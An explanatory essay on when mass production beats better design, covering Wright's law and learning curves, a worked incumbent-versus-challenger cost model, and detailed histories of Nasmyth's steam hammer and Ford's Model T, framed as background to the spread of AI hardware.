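# Technologies that won by scale rather than by new design, and what they suggest about the spread of AI hardware

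## What it means for scale to beat design

An older technology wins by scale rather than by design when buyers stay with it because large-scale production has made it so cheap. The newer design may perform better, or might become cheaper if enough of it were made. The older technology is the incumbent and the newer one is the challenger. When does greater production outweigh a better design?

Possible cases of scale beating design include the steam hammer of 1839, Ford's Model T, American arms production in the Second World War, silicon solar panels, the mass-market microprocessor, and the graphics processors that train and run neural networks. The steam hammer fits the description only in part, and graphics processors are still competing with chips designed from the start for AI. The outcome of that competition will affect how fast advanced AI hardware spreads, which is one reason to ask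 what scale actually did in the older cases.

### Kinds of scale

The word "scale" covers several things that are easy to confuse. Scale in size means that one machine or plant is larger or more powerful than its predecessors, as when a baker buys an oven twice as large as her old one. Scale in volume means making many units of the same product, as when she bakes a thousand identical loaves instead of a hundred.

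A baker's cost per loaf can fall for different reasons. Her rent is the same whether she bakes a hundred loaves a day or a thousand, so the rent per loaf is lower when she bakes more. This is an economy of scale, a fall in unit cost that comes from a larger plant or a higher rate of output at a given time. Her five-hundredth batch also takes less time than her first and has fewer burnt loaves, even if she bakes the same number each day. This is learning, which depends on how much she has baked in total. If she replaces hand kneading with a machine and sells the same loaf, she has made a process improvement, a change in how she makes the product rather than in the product itself.

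The differences between economies of scale, learning and process improvements matter when designs compete. A rival with enough capital can achieve the same economies of scale by building a plant of the same size. Years of learning are harder to acquire, though the rival can try to hire people with that experience. A process improvement may spread to small producers as well as large ones, in which case it gives the large ones no advantage.

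Power stations are an example of scale in size, but size explains only part of the fall in their construction cost. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. They borrowed an estimate that doubling a generating unit's capacity cuts its construction cost per kilowatt by about 12 percent. At that rate, the growth of units between 1908 and 1970 would alone have reduced the cost per kilowatt to 59 percent of its starting level. The cost actually fell to 21 percent. On a logarithmic scale, size accounts for about a third of the fall, though this figure is rough because the estimate is based on units built between 1960 and 1980.

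The classic example of economies of scale is Adam Smith's pin factory of 1776. Ten workers divided the making of a pin into about eighteen operations and produced more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, where a man working alone could not have made twenty. Smith's explanation was the division of labour, which is profitable only if the factory makes and sells a great many pins. He credited it with greater dexterity, less time lost between tasks, and the invention of machines. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that these reasons match almost perfectly those the founder of the learning curve gave 160 years later for the falling cost of aeroplanes. So economies of scale and learning, though easy to tell apart in the bakery example, already overlapped in Smith's account.

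### Wright's law

That founder was Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 he published graphs of the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence, and on logarithmic scales the lines looked straight. A straight line on such scales is a power law:

$$c = c_0 \left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here X is cumulative output, the number of units ever made, and c is the cost of one unit. The cost was c₀ when cumulative output was X₀, and the exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls as output accumulates. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. If b is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. A product that costs 100 dollars after the first thousand units then costs 80 dollars after two thousand, 64 after four thousand and 51 after eight thousand.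 If annual output stays flat, each doubling takes longer than the last, which is why the effect is hard to see in mature products.

Learning rates vary a great deal. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority lie between 5 and 40 percent, and notes that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have not become cheaper over the long run. The estimates in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) work out at about 5 percent for wind turbines, 23 percent for solar modules, 38 percent for DRAM memory chips and 44 percent for transistors. Taken literally, the exponent for milk implies an 83 percent improvement with each doubling of cumulative production, but milk production grew so slowly that a doubling would take about a century. The researchers had to estimate each product's output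 before the records begin, and for slow-growing products that correction inflates the exponent. They think the early studies behind the common 20 percent rule of thumb almost surely reflect a biased sample.

An industry's data can show a perfect learning curve even if nobody learned anything from production. Suppose that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much the industry produces. This is the generalised form of Moore's law, named after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose also that cumulative output, X, grows by a fixed percentage every year. Then cost falls as e^(−mt) and X grows as e^(rt), where t is time and m and r are the two rates. Eliminating t leaves cost proportional to X^(−m/r), which is Wright's law with b = m/r, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979.

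Solar modules fit this relationship closely. In the data Lafond and colleagues used, the price fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.121 a year (about 11 percent), while cumulative output grew at 0.318 (about 37 percent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, which matches their direct estimate of Wright's exponent.

Under Wright's law, cost should fall faster in years when experience grows faster, so erratic output would help to tell the two laws apart. But experience is measured as cumulative output, which grows more steadily than annual output. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing. When annual output grows by about 10 percent a year, the growth rate of cumulative output has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of annual output.

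### How well the law forecasts

Two groups have tested Wright's law by hindcasting, which means using data up to some past year to forecast later years, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws this way on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

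One of the six, Goddard's law, helps separate scale from learning because it makes cost depend only on annual output, as it would under pure economies of scale. It did worse than the others over short horizons, so Nagy and colleagues infer that cumulative output contains information that annual output lacks, and that some learning occurs in addition to economies of scale. But it did not do much worse, which suggests that economies of scale explain a good deal. The test is limited because annual output seldom fell much in these industries. A long slump would better distinguish the two effects, since savings from economies of scale should disappear with the lost output while those from learning should remain.

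Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, fitting each forecast to only five year-to-year changes and looking up to twenty years ahead. Wright's law did only slightly better. Even that advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because they gave it the output that the industry actually went on to achieve, which a real forecaster has to guess. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a recent study of space launch, makes such a guess. It assumes that the payload sent to orbit will keep growing by 13.3 percent a year, and its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from roughly 3,800 dollars to 300 by 2040. When growth is assumed to be steady, Wright's law gives a forecast similar to one based on the date alone.

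The tests also don't show how often large output fails to make a product cheaper, because Lafond and colleagues started from technologies that had improved significantly, and took most of the series from published learning curves. They also stress that nobody has established that output causes costs to fall. Causation can run the other way, because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Wartime orders help separate the two effects because they depended on the war, not the price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) uses them and finds that production experience and outside technical progress mattered to a roughly similar degree.

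McNerney and colleagues also expect any such formula to fail when the product changes substantially, as coal plants did when American law began to require pollution controls. Partly because of those controls, construction cost per kilowatt doubled between 1970 and 1987. Raw material prices limit how far costs can fall, too. A plant's electricity cannot cost less than the coal it burns, however good the plant is, and the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 130 years.

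### A challenger catching up

With those cautions, Wright's law is useful for estimating what a head start is worth. Suppose an incumbent and a challenger both have a learning rate of 20 percent. The challenger has the better design, which would cost half as much as the incumbent's if their makers had equal experience, but its makers have produced only a thousandth as many units.

The experience gap multiplies the challenger's cost by 1,000^0.32, or about 9.2, and its better design halves that. The challenger therefore costs about 4.6 times as much as the incumbent today, and a buyer who compares only prices will conclude that its design is worse.

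The challenger reaches parity when its penalty for inexperience has shrunk to a factor of 2, which its better design offsets. That happens when the incumbent's cumulative output is 2^(1/0.32), or about 8.6 times, the challenger's. The challenger can therefore reach parity with much less experience than the incumbent, but it must first narrow the gap from 1,000-fold to 8.6-fold, a factor of 116. If its cumulative output doubles every year and the incumbent's every two years, the gap halves every two years, and reaching parity takes about 14 years.

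Over those years the challenger's cumulative output has to grow about 13,500-fold. Somebody has to buy all those units while they are still more expensive than the incumbent's, and after seven years they still cost twice as much. The likely buyers are people who especially need what the new design does well, or a government willing to pay the difference.

The result depends heavily on the learning rate. The table keeps everything else the same.

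| Learning rate | Challenger's cost today, relative to the incumbent | Gap in cumulative output at parity | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 times | 96-fold | 7 |
| 20% | 4.6 times | 8.6-fold | 14 |
| 30% | 17 times | 3.8-fold | 16 |

When both technologies learn equally fast, faster learning favors the incumbent, because its accumulated output then gives it a larger cost advantage. The challenger closes the gap by growing faster than the incumbent. If the cumulative output of both doubled every year, the challenger would always be 4.6 times as expensive, even as both became cheaper. If the incumbent's output stopped, the wait for equal costs would fall to about seven years. A better design also shortens the wait. At a 20 percent learning rate, each further halving of the challenger's cost at equal experience saves about six years.

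Way and colleagues studied a similar contest from the investor's side. In their example, the mature technology starts with 100 units of experience and a cost of 1, while the young one starts with one unit, a cost of 2 and a somewhat higher learning rate. An investor who wants low and predictable costs should put everything into the mature technology unless future demand is at least 20 times the young technology's total production so far. In a small market, too little of the young technology is produced for it to become cheap. This is one route to lock-in, where an early lead keeps a technology dominant even if a rival would be better once equally developed.

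The thousandfold gap is the most doubtful assumption in the example, because it implies that experience making one product is no help in making the other. If the same engineers make both in the same factory with the same machines, much of what they learned from the incumbent applies to the challenger, and the gap in experience is far smaller than the gap in units produced.

### Three tests for a victory by scale

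A cheap incumbent and a failed challenger do not prove that scale beat design. Three questions have to be put to each case.

Scale beat design only if a better rival design was available at the time, in a form that the same buyers could have used. The rival must have been better at something they wanted, or cheaper at equal production experience. Costs at equal experience are hard to establish because the losing design never accumulated that experience, so the evidence has to come from engineering, for instance from how much material or labour each design needs. An incumbent that had no better rival may still owe its success to scale.

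A product can have a cost advantage for reasons other than scale, such as low wages, subsidies, cheap materials or a process that small producers could equally have adopted. Given Sahal's result, a smooth learning curve is weak evidence that scale caused the advantage. Better evidence comes from breaking the cost into parts, as McNerney and colleagues did for coal power, or from cases where output changed for reasons unrelated to price.

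An incumbent can be much cheaper because of scale and still win for another reason. Buyers may choose it because their software runs on it, because spare parts are easy to get, or because the challenger's maker went bankrupt for unrelated reasons. The cost advantage decided the outcome if buyers would have switched had the two designs cost the same.

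## The steam hammer, 1839 to 1891

The steam hammer began as a new design that could do work the old hammers could not, though people often cite it as a victory for scale. It did grow, and the falling weight of the largest one, built in 1891, was about fifty times that of the first. When a newer design appeared, it replaced the biggest steam hammers first.

### Tilt and helve hammers

In the early nineteenth century, ironworks shaped heavy pieces of hot iron under tilt and helve hammers. Both had an iron head on the end of a heavy pivoted beam. A water wheel, or sometimes a steam engine, turned a drum with projections called cams, which raised the head. The cams of a tilt hammer pressed down on the tail of the beam, behind the pivot, while those of a helve hammer lifted the beam on the same side of the pivot as the head. As each cam slipped past, the head fell onto the iron on the anvil.

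The head rose only a short way, and the iron on the anvil took up part of that height. James Nasmyth, an engineer at Patricroft near Manchester, recalled in his memoir, *James Nasmyth by James Nasmyth*, that a large workpiece left the hammer "gagged", with almost no room to fall. Suppose a hammer lifts its head 24 inches above the anvil. The head falls 20 inches onto a bar 4 inches thick but only 4 inches onto a shaft 20 inches thick, and a 30-inch shaft does not fit under it. The energy of the blow is the weight of the head times the height of the fall, so the 20-inch shaft gets a fifth as much energy as the bar, although its cross-section is 25 times as large.

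The beam caused two further problems. The head swung in an arc, so its face met the work squarely at only one thickness. The cam raised the head to the same height every time, so the smith had little control over the force of each blow.

In 1839 Francis Humphries, engineer to the Great Western Steam Ship Company, needed a paddle shaft 30 inches in diameter for a new ship, the Great Britain. None of the large firms would take the job. According to Nasmyth, Humphries wrote to him that no forge hammer in England or Scotland was powerful enough, and asked whether he could risk using cast iron.

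### How the steam hammer works

Nasmyth solved this by removing the beam and the cams. In a steam hammer, a tall iron frame holds a steam cylinder directly above the anvil. The piston rod comes out of the bottom of the cylinder, and the hammer, a heavy iron block, hangs from it between vertical guides.

To raise the block, the operator moves a slide valve that lets steam into the cylinder under the piston, pushing the piston and block up. He then moves the valve the other way to let the steam escape, and the block drops straight down under its own weight. He can soften the blow by letting the steam out slowly, or stop the block in mid-air by letting more steam in. Nasmyth claimed that his hammer could crack an egg in a wine glass on the anvil and shake the parish with the next blow. He had heard the teacups rattle in his house a quarter of a mile away.

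This version is single-acting, because steam only lifts. In a double-acting hammer, steam also enters above the piston on the way down and adds its push to gravity. If W is the weight of the block, F the force of the steam on top of the piston and h the height of the fall, the energy of the blow is

$$E = (W + F)\,h$$

If steam pushes the block down with a force equal to the block's weight, the blow carries twice the energy of an unpowered fall from the same height. The fall also takes about 70 percent as long, so the hammer can strike more often.

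The lift no longer depended on the size of a cam. To forge thicker pieces, a maker could build a taller frame with a longer cylinder, and the block would still fall squarely on work of any thickness.

### Who invented it, and when

The idea of a steam hammer was more than fifty years old by 1839. James Watt's patent of April 1784 covered a hammer fixed directly to the piston or piston rod of a steam engine. William Deverell devoted a whole patent to the idea in 1806. In his version, the rising piston compressed the air above it, which then helped drive the hammer down. Neither patent led to a working machine.

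Nasmyth dated his sketch of the steam hammer 24 November 1839. He claimed that he drew it, complete in every essential, little more than half an hour after receiving Humphries's letter. Cantrell and Cookson (2002), in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, doubt this. The firm's letter books show that Nasmyth had a steam hammer in mind that month, but a more primitive one than the sketch shows. Nobody ever forged the *Great Britain*'s paddle shaft, because the company switched the ship to a screw propeller.

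François Bourdon, an engineer at the Schneider ironworks at Le Creusot in Burgundy, built the first working steam hammer, with a block of 2.5 tonnes and a lift of two metres. In July 1840 he and Eugène Schneider had visited Nasmyth's works while Nasmyth was away, and Nasmyth's partner, Holbrook Gaskell, had shown them the sketch. Nasmyth always maintained that Bourdon copied it. But Cantrell and Cookson cite letters Schneider wrote before the visit, which show that Bourdon had already designed a steam hammer. They accept that the English sketch may have influenced the machine he built.

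Nasmyth came across the steam hammer in April 1842 on a visit to Le Creusot, where he admired a large forged crank and asked how Bourdon had made it. The hammer worked, but its piston rod often broke where it joined the block. By his own account, Nasmyth sketched an elastic packing for Bourdon that would absorb the shock.

Accounts of these events disagree on several dates. *The Works Of Messrs. Schneider And Co* (Dredge, 1900) dates Bourdon's hammer to 1840, while *Le Creusot steam hammer*, from the Musée des arts et métiers, dates it to 1841. The Schneiders patented the design in 1841, which may explain the later date. *James Nasmyth*, an online biography from Grace's Guide, gives April 1840 as the date Nasmyth found the hammer. That cannot be right, because Bourdon did not see the sketch until July 1840, and the same biography dates Nasmyth's first visit to France to 1842.

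Nasmyth's British patent dates from June 1842, less than two months after he returned from Le Creusot. Some accounts give 9 December 1842, which is probably when he filed the full description, since patentees at the time had up to six months to do so. The mechanism that made the hammer easier to control was in use by August 1843, although *How Nasmyth's steam hammer revolutionised mechanised hammers*, in Professional Engineering, refers to a patent of 1847 for this improvement.

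### From no orders to 490 sales

At first Nasmyth could not sell any hammers. He sent his design to the heads of the large firms, who admired it, but trade was deeply depressed and they replied that they did not have enough work for the hammers they already owned. He also had no patent yet, because one cost almost £500 and Gaskell would not spend so much on a machine that nobody was ordering. After the visit to Le Creusot, Nasmyth borrowed the money for a patent from his brother-in-law in return for a share of the profits.

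Besides the slump, technical problems held the hammer back. The Low Moor Ironworks, near Bradford, rejected the first one that Nasmyth's firm built for it. In an 1865 article cited by Grace's Guide, Thomas Rowlandson called the original machine practically unworkable and claimed that the firm might have given it up. Gaskell asked Robert Wilson, later a managing partner in the firm, to fix the problem, and Wilson designed a gear that moved the valve automatically.

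The Science Museum Group's *Wilson's self-acting valve gear* describes the mechanism. A small extra steam cylinder constantly pushes the valve towards the position that admits steam under the piston, which keeps the hammer block up unless the valve is reversed. As the block rises, a projection on it strikes a lever, which reverses the valve and lets the block fall. A catch holds the valve in its new position during the fall. The jolt of the blow releases the catch, and the block rises again. The operator can move the lever's pivot to set how high the block rises, then leave the hammer to repeat the same blow.

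Low Moor accepted an improved hammer with this gear on 18 August 1843. Nasmyth's memoir tells it differently: Rushton and Eckersley of Bolton placed the first order, Low Moor followed, and the gear was a later addition that most users eventually dropped. He was right that they dropped it. A report on the Vienna Exhibition of 1873 noted that makers had almost entirely gone back to hand control, because the hammer needed an attendant anyway and could strike a fuller blow when controlled by hand. But Gaskell and the foreman of the smiths both supported Wilson's claim to have made the hammer commercially viable, and Nasmyth never publicly denied it. The gear probably mattered most in persuading the first buyers.

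After that the hammer sold well. Cantrell and Cookson count 490 steam hammers from Nasmyth's works between 1843 and 1856, which brought in more than £250,000, nearly 40 percent of the firm's trade. That is about 35 a year, at a little over £500 each on average. The Admiralty and the Board of Ordnance together bought 61, one in eight. Nine other British customers, among them the London & North Western Railway, bought five or more, and orders came from as far away as Russia, India, Australia and South America. In the United States, Nasmyth transferred his patent to Samuel Merrick, a Philadelphia engineer, who marketed the hammer there. Schneider built 110 steam hammers between 1843 and 1867 and kept 26 of them for its own works.

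Buyers used the hammer for more than thick shafts. Smiths had built up ships' anchors from many small pieces, and the welds between them tended to fail at sea. With a steam hammer they could weld an anchor as a whole and drive out the slag. Nasmyth also used it to force hot iron into dies, or shaped moulds, on the anvil. Gunmakers in Birmingham already stamped small parts this way, and the steam hammer could stamp much larger ones.

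In 1843 Nasmyth applied the same principle to driving piles, the long timbers that support docks and bridges. He described a contest at Devonport dockyard in which his machine drove a pile in four and a half minutes and the conventional method took twelve hours. If his figures are right, the machine was 160 times as fast, but his is the only account, and it compares steam power with muscle power. Users of steam pile drivers soon found that short drops worked better than long ones, because the machine could strike many more blows in the same time and damaged the pile less.

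### Larger and larger hammers

Ships' engines, guns and armour plate kept growing, and the largest hammers grew with them. The table compares four hammers whose falling weight and drop are both known. It leaves out any push from steam above the piston.

| Hammer | Year | Falling weight (tonnes) | Drop (metres) | Energy of a full blow (tonne-metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdon's first, Le Creusot | 1840 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
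| Nasmyth's own, Patricroft | about 1843 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Rushton and Eckersley, Bolton | about 1843 | 5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Schneider's largest, Le Creusot | 1877 | 100 | 5 | 500 |

The energy of a blow rose a hundredfold between the first and the last of these. Krupp, the German steelmaker, held the record for many years with a 50-ton hammer called Fritz, which began operating at Essen in 1861. *A Visit To The Creusot Works* dates the 50-ton hammer to 1875, perhaps because Krupp enlarged an earlier machine. Works at Perm and near St Petersburg in Russia, and at Woolwich in England, followed with hammers of about the same size.

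Schneider began its 100-ton hammer in 1875 and started it on 23 September 1877. According to Dredge, the cylinder was 1.9 metres across and the whole machine was 29.5 metres from the bottom of its foundations to the top. At the pressure the works used, about five kilograms per square centimetre, steam pushed the piston up with a force of roughly 140 tonnes, enough to lift the block. Four furnaces around the hammer reheated the metal, and four steam cranes moved the pieces. Three of the cranes could lift 100 tons and the fourth could lift 150.

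The hammer weighed 550 tons and its anvil block another 750. An anvil has to be much heavier than the block that strikes it, because energy that goes into the anvil's recoil can't deform the metal. By conservation of momentum, when a 100-ton block strikes a 750-ton anvil without bouncing, about 12 percent of the energy goes into moving the anvil. With a 100-ton anvil, half would. A bigger hammer therefore needed a bigger anvil and stronger ground beneath it.

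Schneider's hammer could forge pieces that no smaller hammer could. One was the conning tower of the Italian battleship Lepanto, an armoured ring three metres across with walls 32 centimetres thick. According to Dredge, the hammer had forged 52,000 tons of armour plate and 9,600 tons of guns and other pieces by 1900.

But a larger forging was not always better. In 1855 Nasmyth tried to make a huge wrought-iron gun, which failed because of the iron. According to a newspaper report that Grace's Guide reproduces, such a large mass stayed hot for so long that its fibrous structure broke down, leaving it weaker than cast iron.

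The American steelmaker Bethlehem built the last of the record hammers. It bought the patent rights from Schneider and in 1891 started a hammer of almost the same design, with a falling weight of 125 tons. *The Largest Steam-Hydraulic Forging-Press* records that the hammer ran for only about two years.

### The forging press

Bethlehem replaced the hammer with a hydraulic forging press. A pump forces water at very high pressure into a cylinder, and the water pushes a ram slowly down onto the hot metal. A press at the Elswick works in Newcastle had a cylinder 35 inches across and a water pressure of 3 tons per square inch, which gave a force of nearly 3,000 tons.

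A press's tonnage is the force it exerts, while a hammer's is the weight of its falling block. If a 100-ton block falls five metres and sinks five centimetres into the metal, it exerts an average force of about 10,000 tons, more than three times that of a 3,000-ton press, but only for about a hundredth of a second. The press does the same work by pushing its ram 17 centimetres into the metal, which can take several seconds.

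The extra time matters when the piece is thick. Much of the energy of a sudden blow goes into the metal near the surface, while the slower pressure of a press reaches the middle. A press therefore gives a large forging a more even structure, with fewer hidden flaws. Such flaws are dangerous in the kinds of parts the largest hammers were built to make, such as gun barrels and propeller shafts.

A press also costs less to build and run. Its frame holds the ram and the anvil together, so when the ram pushes down on the metal, the frame takes the strain and the ground supports only the machine's weight. A press therefore doesn't need a 750-ton anvil to resist the shock, or foundations heavy enough to support one. It also doesn't discard a cylinder full of steam after every stroke.

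Ironworks changed from hammers to presses at different times. At Le Creusot, the great hammer forged and bent armour plate until 1886, when, as Dredge describes, hydraulic presses took over the shaping. The hammer lost its main work on armour but stayed in use until 1930. Bethlehem installed two forging presses, of 2,000 and 5,000 tons, in 1887, before it built its hammer. It used the hammer for armour plate until a larger press was ready in 1893, and had demolished it by 1902.

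Smaller steam hammers lasted even longer. Nasmyth's firm built one between 1845 and 1855 that the Royal Mint kept until 1933, according to the Science Museum Group's *Nasmyth's Steam Hammer*. A hammer blow can work a small piece all the way through, and the piece cools quickly, so the smith has to finish it fast. A modern steam or air hammer can strike up to 300 times a minute. A huge ingot stays hot long enough for a slow press to work it. Mechanical presses, in which a motor drives the ram through a crank, later took over much of the smaller work too, but some forges still use the old type of steam hammer.

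### How much did scale decide?

The steam hammer fails the first test for a victory by scale, which is whether a better rival was available to the same buyers. It was a better design than the tilt hammer for large work, and it lost to the hydraulic press, which was better than the steam hammer. The contest came closest to the pattern in the slump of about 1840, when ironmasters admired Nasmyth's machine but kept their old hammers. They kept them because the hammers were standing idle, not because anyone was making tilt hammers cheaply in large numbers.

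There is also little sign that making steam hammers in volume made them cheap. Cantrell and Cookson explain that Nasmyth could not profitably keep such expensive machines in stock, so he built them to order from a large stock of standard patterns, the models from which a foundry makes its moulds. Reusing patterns must have saved some money, but 35 machines a year, in many sizes, was far from mass production. The average price of about £500 cannot show whether the cost of any particular size was falling, because the sizes varied so much. His firm drew one hammer with a block of just one hundredweight (51 kilograms), a hundredth the weight of the one at Bolton. The patent kept profits high. It ran for fourteen years, until June 1856, and Nasmyth retired that December, aged 48, with £110,000.

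Price does not seem to have decided the outcome either. No tilt hammer, however cheap, could have forged a 30-inch shaft. For smaller work that either machine could do, the steam hammer's control over the blow was probably worth paying for.

Size did matter in two ways. First, only a large works could build such machines. Nasmyth had started in 1834 with £63 on a rented floor of a disused cotton mill, where part of an engine he was building crashed through to the glass cutter's below. By the middle of 1838, one family of cotton manufacturers had put more than £40,000 into his new foundry. Cantrell and Cookson regard that outside capital and the hammer itself as the two main reasons for his success. Second, larger ships and engines needed larger forgings, and because the tilt hammer could not be enlarged enough to make them, Nasmyth's customers, the ironmasters, had to buy a new design.

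## The Model T and the moving assembly line

Nasmyth's firm made about 35 steam hammers a year. In 1914, workers at the Ford Motor Company's Highland Park factory in Michigan could assemble 35 car chassis in 15 minutes. Ford made about 15 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927, at a cost that no rival matched until the very end of that period. The Model T is therefore a much better candidate than the steam hammer for a technology that won by scale. But it was already an excellent design before Ford made it in volume, and Ford began losing customers while its costs were still lower than its main rival's.

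### Interchangeable parts

Workers can assemble a machine quickly only if they don't have to adjust its parts. If bolts vary slightly, a skilled fitter has to file each one until it fits its hole. American gunmakers tried to eliminate this filing, partly so that soldiers could repair a broken gun with parts from another. In 1822 John Hall, who made rifles at the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, claimed to have succeeded, though some historians credit Simeon North, a private contractor in Connecticut. The method used special machines to cut the parts and gauges to check them. In *Maintenance*, Brand traces this "armory practice" from the gun factories to Ford, and estimates that manufacturers needed more than a century to make parts as uniform as Ford's.

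A company could dominate a market without interchangeable parts, however. The historian David Hounshell found in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) that Singer led the sewing-machine market while its workers were still filing parts to fit, although its rival Wheeler and Wilson had adopted armoury methods earlier. By 1877, Singer had 75 percent of the world market, according to Macmillan's *American Mechanics and Technological Innovation*. Singer had a large network of sales agents and let customers pay in instalments, which evidently mattered more to buyers than how the factory fitted the parts.

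### How Ford built the car

Ford's system began with the decision to make only one model. In *My Life and Work* (1922), Henry Ford argued that no plant is large enough to make two products, and that a factory must stick to one to get the real savings. If the car stays the same, the company can buy a machine that does only one job and use it constantly for years.

In 1910, men with shovels and wheelbarrows cast the Model T's cylinders by hand. By 1922, each casting had its own set of machines, and 95 percent of the foundry's workers needed to know only one operation, which they could learn in two days. A machine fitted the tubes into 1,200 radiators in eight hours. The car had about 5,000 parts, counting every screw, and the machines made them accurately enough that unskilled men could assemble them without filing them to fit.

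At first Ford's workers assembled each car on one spot and carried the parts to it. In April 1913 the company tried a moving line for assembling the magneto, the small generator that supplies the engine's spark. One man had needed about 20 minutes to assemble a magneto. Ford split the job into 29 operations along the line, which cut the labour to 13 minutes and 10 seconds. Raising the line by eight inches, so that nobody had to stoop, cut it to seven minutes, and adjusting the line's speed cut it to five.

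The chassis, which is the car without its body, came next. The best average for building it in one place was 12 hours and 28 minutes of labour. In the first experiment, a rope and windlass dragged the chassis along a 250-foot line while six men walked beside it and picked up parts from piles on the way. That took 5 hours and 50 minutes. In early 1914 the company raised the line to waist height and divided the work further, among 45 stations. One man put in a bolt, another put on the nut and a third tightened it. Each chassis now took 1 hour and 33 minutes of labour, an eighth of what it had taken when built in one place.

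Ford's Highland Park plant assembled more than 1,200 Model T chassis in eight hours on three parallel lines, or about one every 24 seconds, according to The Henry Ford museum's *Ford Model T Chassis on Assembly Line at the Highland Park Plant*. Each chassis took 93 minutes of labour, so this rate required about 230 men. The museum's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021) mistakes the 93 minutes for the interval between finished cars.

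Some savings did not require a moving line. A foreman timed the men who attached pistons to their rods and found that they spent four hours of a nine-hour day walking. He divided the job into three parts and put a slide on the bench so that the men no longer had to walk. Seven men then made 2,600 assemblies in eight hours, about 2.4 times the old output per man-hour if each man had previously made 175 a day. Henry Ford's account gives 175 as the daily output of all 28 men, which would make the gain far larger, but it also says that each assembly took a man about three minutes, so 175 must have been the output of one man.

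Repeating one movement all day was unpleasant, and the company had trouble keeping its workers. In 1914 it more than doubled the basic wage, to five dollars a day, and shortened the day from nine hours to eight. Henry Ford called this one of his best cost-cutting moves, though it must have been expensive at first. If all 13,000 employees got an extra $2.50 a day for 300 days a year, the raise added about $37 to the cost of each car. The company still cut the price of its touring car, an open car with two rows of seats, by $60 the following year.

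In 1914, Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, while all other American car makers together made 286,770 with 66,350, according to figures cited in *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2023). Ford therefore made about 20 cars per employee and its rivals about four, although many of the rivals' cars were larger and took more work.

### How much cheaper the car became

The table's output figures come from *Model T production years*, and its touring-car prices for 1910 to 1921 come from Henry Ford's book. Most of the market shares come from IEEE Spectrum's *August 1908 the first Ford Model T completed in Detroit*. The output figures exclude Canada, and those up to 1919 are for Ford's financial years. The 1914 financial year had only ten months.

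| Year | Model Ts made (thousands) | Total made so far (thousands) | Price of touring car (dollars) | Ford's share of US car output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 11 | 11 | 850 | 15% (1908) |
| 1910 | 19 | 30 | 950 | – |
| 1911 | 35 | 65 | 780 | – |
| 1913 | 170 | 304 | 600 | nearly half |
| 1914 | 203 | 506 | 550 | 48% |
| 1915 | 308 | 814 | 490 | – |
| 1917 | 735 | 2,051 | 360 | – |
| 1919 | 498 | 3,213 | 525 | about half |
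| 1921 | 972 | 5,589 | 355 | about half |
| 1923 | 2,011 | 8,902 | – | 57% |
| 1925 | 1,912 | 12,735 | 260 (cheapest two-seater) | over half |
| 1926 | 1,554 | 14,290 | – | – |
| 1927 | 400 | 14,690 | – | – |

From 1910 to 1917 the total number of cars made doubled about 6.1 times and the price fell to 38 percent of its starting level, which under Wright's law is a learning rate of about 15 percent. Starting from 1909, when the car was cheaper, gives 11 percent. Eli and colleagues find that the real price roughly halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921. The total number of cars made doubled nine times over that longer period, which gives a similar learning rate of 14 percent.

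Baudin (2011), in *Learning or experience curves*, recalls an analysis by Bruce Henderson in which Model T prices from 1908 to 1927 formed an obvious straight line on logarithmic scales. Real prices fit a straight line less well. They took more than six doublings of output to halve the first time and fewer than three to halve again, which would put the learning rate (the percentage drop in price per doubling) at about 10 percent before 1915 and 22 percent after it.

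These figures are also prices, not costs. Unusually, Henry Ford first set a price low enough to attract more buyers, then made his managers find the savings that would leave a profit. Lower prices therefore led to higher output as well as resulting from it, so the curve cannot show how much of the saving came from experience. The only large fall in output before 1926 is not much help either, because it happened when Ford's factories were busy with war work and prices were rising throughout the economy. Output dropped by a third between 1917 and 1919 and the price rose by almost half, which is consistent with a loss of economies of scale but could also reflect those wartime conditions.

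The moving assembly line contributed less to the fall in the Model T's price than it is given credit for. The touring car's price had already dropped from $950 to $600 before the moving chassis line started, about three-fifths of the whole fall to $360. The line then saved almost 11 hours of labour per chassis, worth about three dollars at the old wage of less than 28 cents an hour. Most of the savings must have come from applying the same methods to thousands of other operations, from cheaper materials, and from spreading the cost of machines over more cars. Nearly all of these savings depended on volume; for example, a firm that sold 1,200 cars a year would waste money by buying a machine that could make 1,200 radiators a day.

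### Other petrol cars

The Model T won by scale rather than design only if its buyers could have bought a better car. Plenty of petrol cars were faster, larger and more comfortable, but few people could afford them. Eli and colleagues put the average price of the car models on sale in 1908 at about $3,000, nearly six years' earnings for a factory worker. The cheap alternatives were poor; the $500 Brush runabout, for example, had a wooden axle and solid rubber tyres.

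The Model T was a better design for the money even before Ford mass-produced it. Unusually strong vanadium steel kept its weight to about 1,200 pounds, so it needed only a small engine and its tyres lasted longer. It stood high enough to clear rutted country roads, and farmers could repair it themselves. Eli and colleagues compared 250 car models of 1916 and found that almost none had as large an engine for their weight at such a low price. A light, plain car would also have been cheaper than a heavy one if Ford had made equal numbers of both, because it contains less metal and fewer parts.

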